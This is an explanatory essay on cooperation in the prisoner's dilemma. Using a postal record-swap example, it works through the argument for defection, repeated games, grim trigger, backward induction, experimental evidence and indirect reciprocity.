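# Can One-Period Payoff Maximisers Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma Without Repetition or Reputation?

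## The one-shot dilemma and the premises behind defection

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both are worse off when both defect than when both cooperate. Researchers in economics, politics, biology and philosophy use the game to model trade between strangers, arms races, pollution and other situations in which people who pursue their own interests may miss a result they would all prefer.

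Most explanations of cooperation in such situations appeal to the future. People who will meet again can reward and punish one another, and people whose conduct others can observe have a reputation to protect. It is much less obvious that players who care only about their next payoff and have no reputation at stake could have a reason to cooperate. Whether they have one depends on what the argument for defection assumes.

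### The game and the proof

Suppose two record collectors agree to swap records by post. On Monday, each must decide whether to send a parcel before learning whether the other has sent one. Sending costs the sender 1, counting the postage and the loss of the record, and a parcel is worth 4 to the person who receives it. If both send, each gains 4 − 1 = 3. If neither sends, each gets 0. If only one sends, the sender loses 1 and the other gains 4.

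| Payoff to one player | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate (send) | R = 3 | S = −1 |
| Defect (keep) | T = 4 | P = 0 |

R is the reward for mutual cooperation, S the "sucker's" payoff, T the temptation to defect and P the punishment for mutual defection. Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. Many authors add the condition 2R > T + S, so that players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating steadily; here 6 > 3. Biely, Dragosits and Thurner, in *Prisoner's dilemma on co-evolving networks under perfect rationality*, use the same four numbers in a model of players who choose their partners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes a similar exchange, of coloured caps, and points out that any market for mutually beneficial exchange must overcome or avoid the dilemma.

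Now let p be the probability, in one collector's opinion, that the other will send. An expected payoff weights each possible payoff by its probability, so defecting has an expected payoff of pT + (1 − p)P and cooperating has one of pR + (1 − p)S. Subtracting the second from the first gives

p(T − R) + (1 − p)(P − S).

Both brackets are positive, because T > R and P > S. The weights p and 1 − p are never negative and cannot both be zero, so the whole expression is positive for every p from 0 to 1. Therefore pT + (1 − p)P > pR + (1 − p)S, and the collector does better to keep the record. With the numbers above, the difference is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1. Defecting yields 1 more than cooperating, the cost of the parcel, whatever the collector believes.

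Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, calls T − R the greed or temptation term and P − S the fear or risk term. A player's only reason to defect is greed if they feel sure the other will cooperate, and fear if they feel sure the other will defect. The postal swap is a special case in which the two terms are equal.

Defection strictly dominates cooperation, meaning that it gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does. A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff given what the others are expected to do, so defection is always the best response here. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Mutual defection is the only one in this game. If both collectors send, either could raise their payoff from 3 to 4 by keeping the record instead. If only one sends, that collector could raise their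 payoff from −1 to 0 in the same way.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, each player needs to know only their own payoffs for the argument for defection to work. Neither has to believe that the other is rational or know what the other wants. The sizes of the payoffs don't matter either, because dominance depends only on their order.

### From the Rand experiment to three meanings of "one-shot"

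The game comes from an experiment that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the Rand Corporation, ran in January 1950. They had two colleagues play it a hundred times in succession for pennies. Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, reports that the payoffs differed between the two players. If both had always defected, they would have earned nothing and 50 cents respectively over the hundred rounds. If both had always cooperated, they would have earned 50 cents and a dollar. They earned 40 and 65 cents. Flood and Dresher took this as evidence against the hypothesis that people tend to play Nash equilibria, and Flood (1958), in *Some Experimental Games*, suggested a "split-the-difference principle" to supplement the theory.

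A few months later, the mathematician Albert Tucker invented the story of the prisoners to explain the game to an audience of psychologists at Stanford. He wrote it for a handout that Rasmusen (2005) dates to May 1950. In the familiar version, the police hold two accomplices in separate cells. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both serve a shorter sentence, and if both stay silent, both receive token sentences. Silence is cooperation and confession is defection. Tucker often gets credit for the name too, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it first appeared in print in a 1957 book by Luce and Raiffa.

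John Nash told Flood and Dresher that their experiment, which was meant to test his equilibrium, had a design flaw. The two players, both colleagues of theirs, could react to each other's earlier choices, so they had played what Nash called "one large multimove game" (quoted in Roth) rather than a hundred separate games. Nash suggested rotating the players and telling them nothing about anyone's choices until all the trials were over.

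That objection still matters, because people now use the word "one-shot" for situations that differ in just this respect:

- **A game played once.** The collectors swap on one Monday and never deal with each other again, and nothing that either does has later consequences for them.
- **A game played many times by players who value only the next round.** Biely and colleagues study agents of this kind, who play round after round but maximise only the payoff they expect in the next turn. Such a player is a one-period maximiser, or myopic. Earlier rounds may have settled who the player's partners are and what the player expects of them. Later rounds will take place, but they have no weight in the decision.
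- **One round of a game whose later rounds the players value.** The payoffs T, R, P and S then cover only part of what is at stake on Monday.

A player who plays once and a player who ignores everything beyond the next round make the same calculation, which leaves out later payoffs. Later payoffs also drop out in Nash's rotation scheme, because today's choice cannot influence how later partners treat a player. Players may care a great deal about later rounds, but their payoffs in those rounds are the same whether they cooperate or defect today.

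In *The Parable of the Prisoners*, Guerra-Pujol (2013) argues that the dilemma is inescapable in its one-shot version. The proof confirms this for a game played only once by players with no other choices to make. It is less clear whether the claim holds for myopic players in a continuing population, since they may gain or lose partners in the next round.

### Four assumptions about the player

The term "one-period maximiser" combines four assumptions that can fail separately. The player cares only about their own payoff, maximises it, looks one period ahead, and has some belief about what others will do.

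Self-regard means that the player puts no value on what the other receives. Hashidate writes a player's utility as own payoff plus α times the other's payoff, where α measures altruism and a purely self-regarding player has α = 0. Sending a parcel costs 1 and gives the other collector 4, so a collector with α above one quarter gains by sending, whatever the other does. Such a person still maximises and may still look only one period ahead. (Whether *homo oeconomicus*, the model of a person as a consistent maximiser, covers such a person depends on whether one reads "self-interest" narrowly or widely.)

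The proof that players will defect also assumes that they maximise their payoffs. It does not cover a player who copies successful neighbours, follows a rule of thumb or makes mistakes. Such a player may cooperate, and may even do well by cooperating.

Beliefs don't affect the proof, because the inequality holds for every p, but they matter once another assumption is dropped. Suppose that being exploited is worse than in the postal swap, so that S = −3 with the other payoffs unchanged, and take a player with α = ½. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 to this player and defecting is worth 4 − 1.5 = 2.5. Against a defector, cooperating is worth −3 + 2 = −1 and defecting is worth 0. This player therefore wants to match the other's action, and cooperates only if p is above one third. Two equally generous people could act differently because they expect different things of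 strangers. Hashidate shows more generally that where fear outweighs greed, a cooperative and an uncooperative equilibrium can both exist with the same payoffs and the same correct beliefs about how altruistic people are.

People often cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas that they play only once, both in the laboratory and outside it, as Hashidate also notes. The proof still holds, because it covers only players who meet its premises, but this cooperation indicates that many people don't meet at least one of them. We cannot tell from the cooperation rate alone whether they care about the other person, suspect that someone will find out, or haven't worked out that defecting gives them a higher payoff.

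### The five premises

Take a player who does maximise. The argument that this player will defect has five premises:

1. Only the player's own payoffs matter.
2. Only the coming period matters.
3. The other's action does not depend on the player's own.
4. Whom and how many the player plays does not depend on the player's own action.
5. The players cannot change the payoffs.

In the postal swap, defecting yields 1 more per game than cooperating, so we can see how the case for defection depends on each premise by asking what would offset that advantage if the premise were false.

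The proof uses Premise 1 at the start, where it compares only a player's own payoffs, T, R, P and S. The calculation with α showed that relaxing this premise matters only if the player gives the other's payoff a weight of more than one quarter.

The comparison also includes only the current round's payoffs, which is premise 2. If sending a parcel on Monday raised the present value of the collector's later swaps by more than 1, sending would be the better choice. That present value depends on the discount factor δ, the weight a player puts on the next round.

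Premise 3 is easy to overlook because it consists in writing the same letter p on both sides of the inequality. Let p_C be the probability that the other player cooperates if the player cooperates, and p_D the probability that the other cooperates if the player defects. Cooperating is then worth 3p_C − (1 − p_C) = 4p_C − 1, and defecting is worth 4p_D. Cooperating is worth more when p_C exceeds p_D by more than one quarter. With p_C = 0.9 and p_D = 0.5, it is worth 2.6 and defecting is worth 2. Philosophers disagree about what "if" means here. Two players who think very alike will probably make the same choice, so each one's choice is evidence about the other's, although neither can influence the other. Some philosophers hold that such evidence belongs in the calculation. Others hold that only causal influence does, which makes p_C and p_D equal. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, built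 independence into the theory from the outset by assuming that the players act separately and do not collaborate.

The proof relies on premise 4 because it compares one game with one game and keeps the partner the same in both. A collector with three reliable partners earns 9 by sending to all of them and 12 by sending to none. If sending also brought in two more reliable partners in the same period, the collector would earn 15. The kind of partner can matter as much as the number. Some process might match senders with other senders, which would give a sender a better chance of receiving a parcel even if nobody changed their conduct. Algebraically, this looks like a failure of premise 3, since p_C is again higher than p_D. But here the difference arises because the collector's choice affects whom the collector meets, and that choice is no evidence of what any particular person will do.

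Finally, the four payoffs must stay fixed (premise 5). Suppose both collectors sign an enforceable contract under which anyone who fails to send pays a fine of 2. Keeping the record then yields 2 against a sender and −2 against a non-sender, while sending still yields 3 and −1, so cooperation becomes the dominant choice. The contract changes the payoffs only because it is enforceable; a friendly telephone call on Sunday would not change them. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves a lemma that a player with prisoner's dilemma payoffs defects whatever messages are exchanged and whatever the player believes. A promise can therefore raise p without changing the player's choice, because the proof holds for every p.

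The conclusion follows from the five premises, so anyone who thinks that a maximiser can have reason to cooperate must either describe a situation in which one of them is false or argue that one of them was never justified. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of how language-model agents behave in social dilemmas, likewise says that rational players ought to defect "in the absence of additional mechanisms or meta-reasoning". Repetition, contracts and the choice of partners are mechanisms, while reasoning from one's own choice to that of a similar player would be meta-reasoning.

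Removing a premise invalidates the proof but does not by itself produce cooperation. David Hume described two neighbouring farmers, one whose corn is ripe today and one whose corn will be ripe tomorrow. The second farmer moves first, deciding today whether to help with the neighbour's harvest. The neighbour moves second, deciding tomorrow whether to return the help. Because the neighbour's decision can depend on whether any help came, Premise 3 is false for the first mover. But with the payoffs of the postal swap, a second mover who has received help gets 4 by staying at home and 3 by returning it. The first mover foresees this, expects −1 from helping and 0 from not helping, and stays at home too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such games "equilibrium" dilemmas, because mutual defection is still the only equilibrium even though defection no longer dominates, and contrasts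 them with "dominance" dilemmas like the original.

### Structural options and the identity of the game

The collectors in the example can only send or keep, but a real collector might also stop writing to a partner who sent nothing last month, start writing to somebody new, or agree to trade only if both sides leave a deposit. Structural options like these are choices other than cooperating or defecting that change whom one plays, how many one plays, or on what terms. Dropping and adding partners bears on premise 4, and the deposit bears on premise 5. Having such an option does not by itself make premise 4 false. If a collector can drop unreliable partners equally well whether or not the collector sends parcels, the option may be useful, but the set of partners still does not depend on sending. It depends on sending only if other people respond to what the collector does, or if the collector's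 own choice opens up partners who would otherwise be out of reach.

Adding structural options also raises the question of whether the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics such as Robert Sugden and Ken Binmore object to treating the dilemma as a problem of cooperation to be solved. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of the game, so they argue that the problem would have no solution and that anything that makes cooperation rational must have replaced the game with another. One such game could be the stag hunt, in which a player gets more from mutual cooperation than from defecting on a cooperator. The postal swap becomes a stag hunt if a collector who keeps a record after receiving one has to pay a fine of 2, because T then falls from 4 to 2, below R = 3. Mutual sending and mutual keeping are then both equilibria, and each collector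 must decide whether to trust the other to send.

Biely and colleagues, by contrast, present their model as resolving the prisoner's dilemma. Two players are linked if they play the dilemma with each other in each period, and the payoffs on every link are still 4, 3, 0 and −1. An agent who could change only their action towards an existing neighbour would always do better to defect. But agents in the model choose their action and their links together, and only those who cooperate can form new links. A critic who follows Binmore could accept every calculation and still say that these agents are playing a different game. The two sides agree about the payoffs on each link and the choices open to each agent, but differ over whether "the dilemma" means the game on a single link or the whole decision an agent faces.

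## Repetition and the value of future rounds

Suppose the two collectors swap records on the first Monday of every month and have not agreed when to stop. Each can decide what to do in March based on what the other did in February, so a collector who withholds a record may be worse off in later swaps. If the collectors care about those later swaps, premise 2 is false and the proof no longer applies to them. How much they have to care before cooperating is in their interest depends on the payoffs and on how each responds to a defection.

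### Grim trigger

The harshest response is the grim trigger strategy. A player who follows it cooperates in the first round and goes on cooperating until someone defects, and then defects in every later round. Let both collectors follow it. With a discount factor of δ, a payoff two months away has a weight of δ², one three months away a weight of δ³, and so on. A collector who always sends receives R every month, which is worth

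R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A collector who keeps the record this month receives T now. The other will never send again, so the best the first collector can do from then on is to keep as well and receive P each month. That is worth T + δP/(1 − δ) in total. Sending is therefore at least as good if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

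δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the postal swap, the threshold is (4 − 3)/(4 − 0) = 1/4, so two collectors who value next month's payoff at least a quarter as much as this month's can keep swapping indefinitely. Waiting a few months before defecting doesn't change this, because a collector faces the same comparison every month.

| Discount factor δ | Value of always sending | Value of keeping now |
|---|---|---|
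| 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 3.33 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 4 |

The threat is credible because, once somebody has defected, each collector expects the other to keep every record from then on, and the best response is to do the same. The strategies form a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that they remain an equilibrium after any history of play.

The discount factor combines patience with the chance that there will be a next round. If a collector values next month's payoff at 0.9 of today's and thinks there is a one in five chance that the swaps will continue, then δ is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the collector should keep the record. For a one-period maximiser the patience term is zero, so δ is zero even if the swaps are certain to continue for decades. The maximiser therefore compares only the payoffs in the top row of the table, 3 against 4, and this comparison is the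 same in the two-hundredth month as in the first. The other collector's threat is real, and the one-period maximiser may foresee its consequences, but they don't affect the choice.

Pairing a one-period maximiser with a patient player does not help either. The one-period maximiser will keep the record every month whatever happens, so the patient player would lose 1 a month by sending and gain nothing. Both players need a δ of at least 1/4 for repetition to sustain cooperation. One-period maximisers have a reason to cooperate only if cooperating raises their payoff in the same round.

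### The folk theorem

Grim trigger supports steady cooperation among patient players, but many other patterns of play are also equilibria. The general result is the folk theorem, called that because game theorists knew it before anyone had published it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, state that any individually rational outcome can arise as a Nash equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game if players discount the future little enough. An outcome is individually rational if it gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others can force on that player. In the swap that payoff is 0, because a collector who never sends cannot get less than 0, and a partner who never sends ensures the collector gets no more.

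Sufficiently patient players can therefore sustain any feasible pair of average payoffs above 0 in equilibrium. Suppose one collector sends every month and the other only every second month. The reliable collector averages (3 − 1)/2 = 1 and the other (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5. If both are patient enough and will stop sending for good after any departure from this pattern, neither gains by departing from it. The reliable collector accepts this apparently exploitative arrangement because the alternative is 0. Constant mutual defection is also an equilibrium at every value of δ, because a player who expects the other to defect for ever can do no better than defect.

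The theory thus shows that patient players can cooperate, but it does not predict that they will. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, quote the economist Jean Tirole, who called the multiplicity of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches". They also discuss a way to narrow down the equilibria that starts from each player's uncertainty about the other's strategy.

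Suppose a collector thinks that the other follows grim trigger with probability μ and otherwise never sends. Following grim trigger is worth 3/(1 − δ) against the first kind of partner and −1 against the second, because the collector loses one parcel and then stops. Never sending is worth 4 and 0. Grim trigger is better if

3μ/(1 − δ) − (1 − μ) ≥ 4μ, or μ ≥ (1 − δ)/(3δ).

At δ = 1/4 the collector has to be certain that the partner will cooperate. At δ = 0.4 an even chance is enough, and economists then call cooperation risk dominant. At δ = 7/8 a chance of one in 21 is enough. A larger loss from being exploited raises the confidence a player needs before risking the first parcel, although this loss does not appear in the grim trigger condition.

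### When both players know the last round

All this assumes that there is always some chance of another round. Suppose instead that the collectors agree on exactly ten swaps. In the tenth, cooperating can't earn them anything in later swaps, so both keep their records. In the ninth, both know that the tenth will go badly whatever they do, so they keep their records then too. The same reasoning applies to the eighth swap and so on back to the first. This argument is called backward induction, and it holds even if the collectors are patient enough to value a payoff in the tenth month as much as one today.

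People don't behave like this, as Flood and Dresher's hundred-round experiment indicated. One possible reason is that backward induction requires a great deal of shared certainty. According to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible.

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, keep the number of rounds certain and make the players uncertain about each other. They call the players Row and Column. Column believes that there is a small probability q that Row can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying whatever the other player did in the round before. Otherwise Row is an ordinary player who wants the highest total payoff. Kreps and colleagues then show, in several steps, what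 this small doubt does:

1. If Row ever does something that tit-for-tat would not do, Column knows that Row is an ordinary player. Backward induction takes over and both defect until the end. With the payoffs of the swap, Row gets at most 4 from that move and nothing afterwards.
2. Column can cooperate until Row first defects and then defect for good. With n rounds left this earns at least 3qn − 1 on average, which grows with n.
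3. An ordinary Row who imitates tit-for-tat ends up at most 5 behind Column, because Column can get ahead only by one unreturned defection. Row's payoff from imitation therefore also grows with n, and for large enough n it exceeds the 4 that Row could get by defecting.

Row therefore plays tit-for-tat until near the end, and Column does better by cooperating for most of the game. The number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that depends on q but not on the length of the game. If q is one in ten, the formula from Kreps and colleagues implies that Row will imitate tit-for-tat in the swap whenever more than 42 rounds remain. They point out that their bounds are loose, so cooperation may continue well past that point.

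The result holds even if Column knows that Row is an ordinary player, as long as Row isn't sure that Column knows. Row then still has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat, and Column has a reason to act as if deceived. The result requires only that it not be common knowledge that Row is an ordinary player.

The kind of doubt matters more. In a second model, each player thinks the other might prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator. Cooperating until the last few rounds is then an equilibrium, but so is always defecting. If the doubt concerns only one of the players, always defecting is the only equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin show more generally that a theorist can support any outcome the folk theorem allows in the infinite game by choosing a suitable kind of "irrationality", however small its probability. Anyone who uses the tit-for-tat model to explain cooperation therefore has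 to argue that tit-for-tat is the kind of irrationality people suspect in one another.

Kreps and colleagues describe Column's belief as Row's reputation, although here only Column, the current partner, holds that belief. A one-period maximiser in Row's place would have no reason to preserve it, because Row cooperates to gain in later rounds. A player with δ = 0 gives those rounds no weight and takes the 4 at once.

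Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit computer programs that would play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against one another. Tit-for-tat was among the simplest entries and had the highest total score, and it won again in a second, larger tournament whose entrants knew about the first. Axelrod also simulated a population in which successful programs multiplied, and cooperation spread. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, attributed that result to the simulation's limited set of strategies, which allowed many cooperative equilibria but none of pure defection. In Nachbar's own simulations, which kept the equilibrium structure of the finite game, partial cooperation could flourish for long periods, but defectors eventually eliminated it. Axelrod ranked the programs by their totals over many rounds.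 If he had scored them on a single round, a program that defected would have scored higher than one that cooperated against the same opponent.

### Laboratory evidence

Experimenters cannot run an infinite game, so they make the end unpredictable. In the method Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced in 1978, the game continues after each round with a probability that the subjects know, which corresponds to δ. When they raised this probability from 0.105 to 0.895, first-round cooperation rose only from 19% to 36%. However, their subjects played against a programmed strategy instead of each other, and were not paid in proportion to the points they scored.

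Dal Bó removed both problems in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005). He had 390 undergraduates at UCLA play each other anonymously for money. In half the sessions, a subject rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game went on, with continuation probabilities of 0, 1/2 and 3/4. In the other half, the games lasted exactly one, two or four rounds, the average lengths those probabilities produce. Dal Bó rotated partners, much as Nash had wanted in 1950, so that no two subjects met in more than one game and nothing a subject did could influence how later partners behaved.

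Once subjects had some experience, they cooperated about 9% of the time in one-shot games, 27% when the continuation probability was 1/2, and 37% when it was 3/4. Game length alone could not explain the increase. In the first round, 35% cooperated in a four-round game, compared with 46% in a game with an expected length of four rounds. In the fourth round, the figures were 11% and 35%. Subjects who knew they had reached the last round behaved much like subjects in a one-shot game.

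Dal Bó also used two sets of payoffs that differ only slightly. In one, T, R, P and S were 100, 65, 35 and 10, and in the other they were 100, 75, 45 and 10. Under the grim trigger condition, the threshold is 35/65, or about 0.54, for the first set and 25/55, or about 0.45, for the second. At a continuation probability of 1/2, which lies between the two thresholds, both players cooperated in 3% of rounds with the first set and 19% with the second. The difference between the sets fits the theory well, though 19% is far below the steady cooperation that the second set makes possible.

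Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey pools the choices of 2,415 subjects in 15 studies, including Dal Bó's. The main reason earlier experimenters had found so little, it turns out, is that their subjects played only one repeated game. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated how first-round cooperation would have changed with experience under Roth and Murnighan's payoffs:

| First-round cooperation | Continuation 0.105 | Continuation 0.5 | Continuation 0.895 |
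|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and Murnighan's result | 19% | 30% | 36% |
| Estimate, first repeated game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Estimate, seventh | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Estimate, fifteenth | 20% | 50% | 81% |

As subjects gain experience, they learn to defect when the game is likely to end soon and to cooperate when it is likely to continue. By their seventh repeated game, 14% cooperated in the first round when the payoffs and the continuation probability ruled out a cooperative equilibrium, compared with 49% when they allowed one.

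That 49% is an average over very different cases. One experiment used payoffs equivalent to the postal swap's and a continuation probability of 7/8, and 86% of subjects cooperated in the first round of the seventh game. With the same continuation probability but a slightly larger temptation and a much larger loss from being exploited, only about a third cooperated, although cooperation was still both an equilibrium and risk dominant. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that cooperation becomes common only where it is worth trying even for players who seriously doubt their partners. In the swap at 7/8, as we saw, a one in 21 chance of a cooperative partner is enough to make it worth trying.

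Games with a fixed end gave less consistent results. In some studies subjects learned to defect earlier, as backward induction suggests, and in others they learned to defect later. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reanalyses data from 340 subjects in five earlier experiments and reports a new one run at New York University. In the new experiment, subjects played up to 30 games of either four or eight rounds, with payoffs that made cooperation either fairly easy or difficult.

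Embrey and colleagues found that subjects were learning two things at once. Beginners switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice, most came to use "threshold strategies", in which a player cooperates as long as the other does, up to some chosen round, and then defects for the rest of the game. This raised cooperation in the early rounds. But the best response to a partner who will start defecting in round seven is to start in round six, and subjects gradually learned that too. In the easy eight-round game, first-round cooperation rose to nearly 90%, while among pairs that got past the first round, the most common point of breakdown moved about one round earlier for every ten games. Embrey and colleagues also fitted a learning model to each subject and simulated a thousand games. In the easy eight-round game, some cooperation in the early rounds remained after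 those thousand games, but it was still declining.

It is less clear how far the doubts Kreps and colleagues describe account for this. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the model directly and judged it a good predictor of their subjects' behaviour. Embrey and colleagues removed the most cooperative subjects from their simulations and found that cooperation unravelled only a little faster. Perhaps a few genuine cooperators matter mainly because others believe they exist, but the simulations don't establish this.

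The experiments leave little doubt that the prospect of later rounds changes what people do. In Dal Bó's one-shot games, which lacked that prospect, cooperation fell from 26% in the first game to 5% in the tenth. By then most subjects defected, as the proof shows a one-period maximiser would.

### Recognising opponents

*Emergence of cooperation due to opponent-specific responses in Prisoner's Dilemma* (Morozov and Feigel, 2026) reports high levels of cooperation without kinship, spatial structure or explicit reciprocity. The result requires only that an individual's willingness to cooperate varies with the opponent, for example with the opponent's appearance or pattern of behaviour. However, the study looked at evolving populations, and its simulations included neural networks playing repeated games, according to Neuroscience News' *Cooperation Emerges Naturally Through Recognition*.

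Morozov explained the idea in an interview with Nautilus, *Does Cooperation Beat Cheating After All?* (2026). Mutual cooperation gives each player 10 points, mutual defection gives nothing, and a defector who meets a cooperator gains 20 while the cooperator loses 10. If each individual has a single probability of cooperating with everyone, the population collapses into defection within about 500 generations. If the probability can differ between groups of opponents, groups emerge whose members cooperate with each other and cheat outsiders. A group can spread quickly because many others cooperate with it. If its members also cooperate among themselves, the population settles on a plateau until a new mutant overturns it. If they don't, the population collapses.

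The model departs from the argument for defection even before the five premises, because its individuals do not maximise anything. The individuals have tendencies, and selection makes the tendencies that have earned the most more common. Premise 3 also fails, because an individual's type influences both how opponents treat it and how it treats them. Within a group that favours its own members, those who cooperate therefore meet with more cooperation. Premise 2 is harder to assess. No individual looks ahead, but the mechanism requires opponents to recognise each other consistently over multiple encounters, so it does not describe strangers who meet once.

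Recognising opponents would not change a one-period maximiser's decision in such a population. Against an opponent who cooperates nine times in ten, cooperating yields 8 on average and defecting yields 18. Against one who cooperates one time in ten, cooperating yields −8 and defecting yields 2. Knowing the opponent gives the player a better estimate of p, the probability that the opponent cooperates, but defecting yields 10 more at every p.

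## Reputation and who has a reason to earn it

A collector who swaps with a different stranger every month has no regular partner who could retaliate, but the next stranger may have heard how the collector treated the last one. Reputation can support cooperation in this way only if information about a player's conduct reaches people who will deal with that player later, and the player cares what those people will do. On eBay, buyers and sellers rate one another after each sale, and anyone can look up the ratings from the past twelve months, as Nowak and Sigmund explain in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity* (2005). A seller who plans to close the account tonight may have the same rating as one who plans to trade for years, but has much less reason to protect it.

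A one-period maximiser can still use other people's track records. A collector who sends nothing expects 3.6 from a partner who sends nine times in ten and 0.4 from one who sends one time in ten, so track records are well worth checking before choosing a partner. But sending nothing is still the better choice with either partner, so the collector uses the information only to find somebody to exploit. If reliable partners check track records too, they may turn the collector away, and the collector loses up to 3.6 this month because of their own behaviour in earlier months. Sending a parcel now would improve the collector's track record only from next month, which a one-period maximiser ignores. Reputation could affect the decision if the reward arrived in the same period, for instance if a satisfied partner's recommendation brought in new partners at once.

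### Indirect reciprocity

Under direct reciprocity, the person I helped helps me in return, whereas under indirect reciprocity somebody else helps me because they know that I helped. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, model a population in which potential donors and recipients are paired at random and will almost certainly never meet again. The donor can give the recipient a benefit b at a cost c. Helping raises the donor's "image score" by one, refusing lowers it by one, and donors use the recipient's score to decide whether to help.

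A simpler version has only two scores. A player's record is good if they helped the last time they could, and bad if they refused. Others know the record with probability q. Suppose everybody else is a discriminator, who helps unless they know that the recipient's record is bad. In the postal swap, where each collector is donor and recipient at once, someone who always sends earns b − c = 3 a month. Someone who never sends receives a parcel only from partners who don't know this, and so earns (1 − q)b = 4(1 − q). Sending is better if

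b − c > (1 − q)b, or q > c/b.

With c = 1 and b = 4, partners must know a player's record more than a quarter of the time. Nowak and Sigmund note that this condition resembles Hamilton's rule, under which animals evolve to help relatives if their relatedness exceeds c/b.

This comparison treats all months alike, but in the first month that a collector keeps a record instead of sending it, the collector's reputation is still good and the partner still sends. The expected loss of 4q comes a month later, so it must be multiplied by δ. Sending is then better only if δq > c/b. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives the same condition for reinforcement learners, which are programs that adjust their behaviour to the rewards they receive. If everyone knows everyone's reputation, so that q = 1, a collector needs a δ above 1/4, the same threshold as under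 grim trigger. At δ = 0.5, partners must know the collector's reputation more than half the time, and at δ = 0, sending is not better even if they always know it.

The players in Nowak and Sigmund's model don't look ahead, but later rounds still count in selection because players have offspring in proportion to their total payoff over many rounds. Discriminators can resist defectors only if the average number of rounds in a lifetime exceeds (bq + c)/(bq − c). With the swap's numbers, that is about 1.7 rounds if q = 1, 3 rounds if q = 0.5 and 11 rounds if q = 0.3. This threshold is always greater than 1, so a single round is never enough.

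Information also becomes scarcer in larger groups. In one set of simulations, about ten randomly chosen players observed each interaction. Over the long run, cooperative strategies made up 90% of a population of 20, 47% of a population of 50 and 18% of a population of 100.

### Image scoring and standing

Image scoring counts every refusal against the donor, including a refusal to help a known cheat, which weakens the threat of refusal it relies on. A collector who refuses a cheat saves 1 now and loses 4δq next month through a worse record. If δq is above 1/4, as it must be for cooperation to be worthwhile, the collector does better to send the cheat a parcel. If everyone reasons this way, cheats keep receiving parcels and a bad record has no consequences. Nowak and Sigmund raise this puzzle in their 2005 review. Geng and colleagues avoid it in their image-scoring simulation by requiring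 agents to refuse anyone with a bad record, so the agents only learn how to treat partners with a good one.

The economist Robert Sugden had already proposed a rule based on "standing", under which a player in good standing can refuse to help a cheat without losing that standing. A stricter rule, called "judging", also penalises players who help cheats.

| What the donor does | Image scoring | Standing | Judging |
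|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a partner with a good record | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses a partner with a good record | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Has a good record and refuses a partner with a bad one | Bad | Good | Good |
| Helps a partner with a bad record | Good | Good | Bad |

Under standing, a collector who refuses a cheat saves 1 and loses nothing, so the threat is credible. According to *A tale of two defectors*, standing can also sustain indirect reciprocity when players sometimes make errors, while image scoring cannot. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa checked all 4,096 combinations of 256 ways to assess a donor and 16 ways to act on the assessments. Only eight were evolutionarily stable and kept cooperation going. These "leading eight" include standing and judging but not image scoring. Geng and colleagues find that learners can sustain all eight if records are almost always known and the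 discount factor exceeds c/b, so the better rules don't help a player with δ = 0 either.

Standing requires more information, because an observer who sees a refusal has to know whether it was deserved, which may depend on whether an earlier refusal was justified, and so on. People may not trust observers to work this out. In experiments that Nowak and Sigmund review, players who had justifiably refused a defector became more likely to donate in the next round, as if to make up for the refusal.

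### Punishment among strangers without records

Strangers can cooperate even if nobody has a record. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, considers players who meet a random partner in each round, cannot tell who that partner is, and know only what has happened to them personally. Each player cooperates until a partner defects against them, and then defects against everybody. The players they defect against start doing the same, so a single defection spreads and eventually reaches the person who started it.

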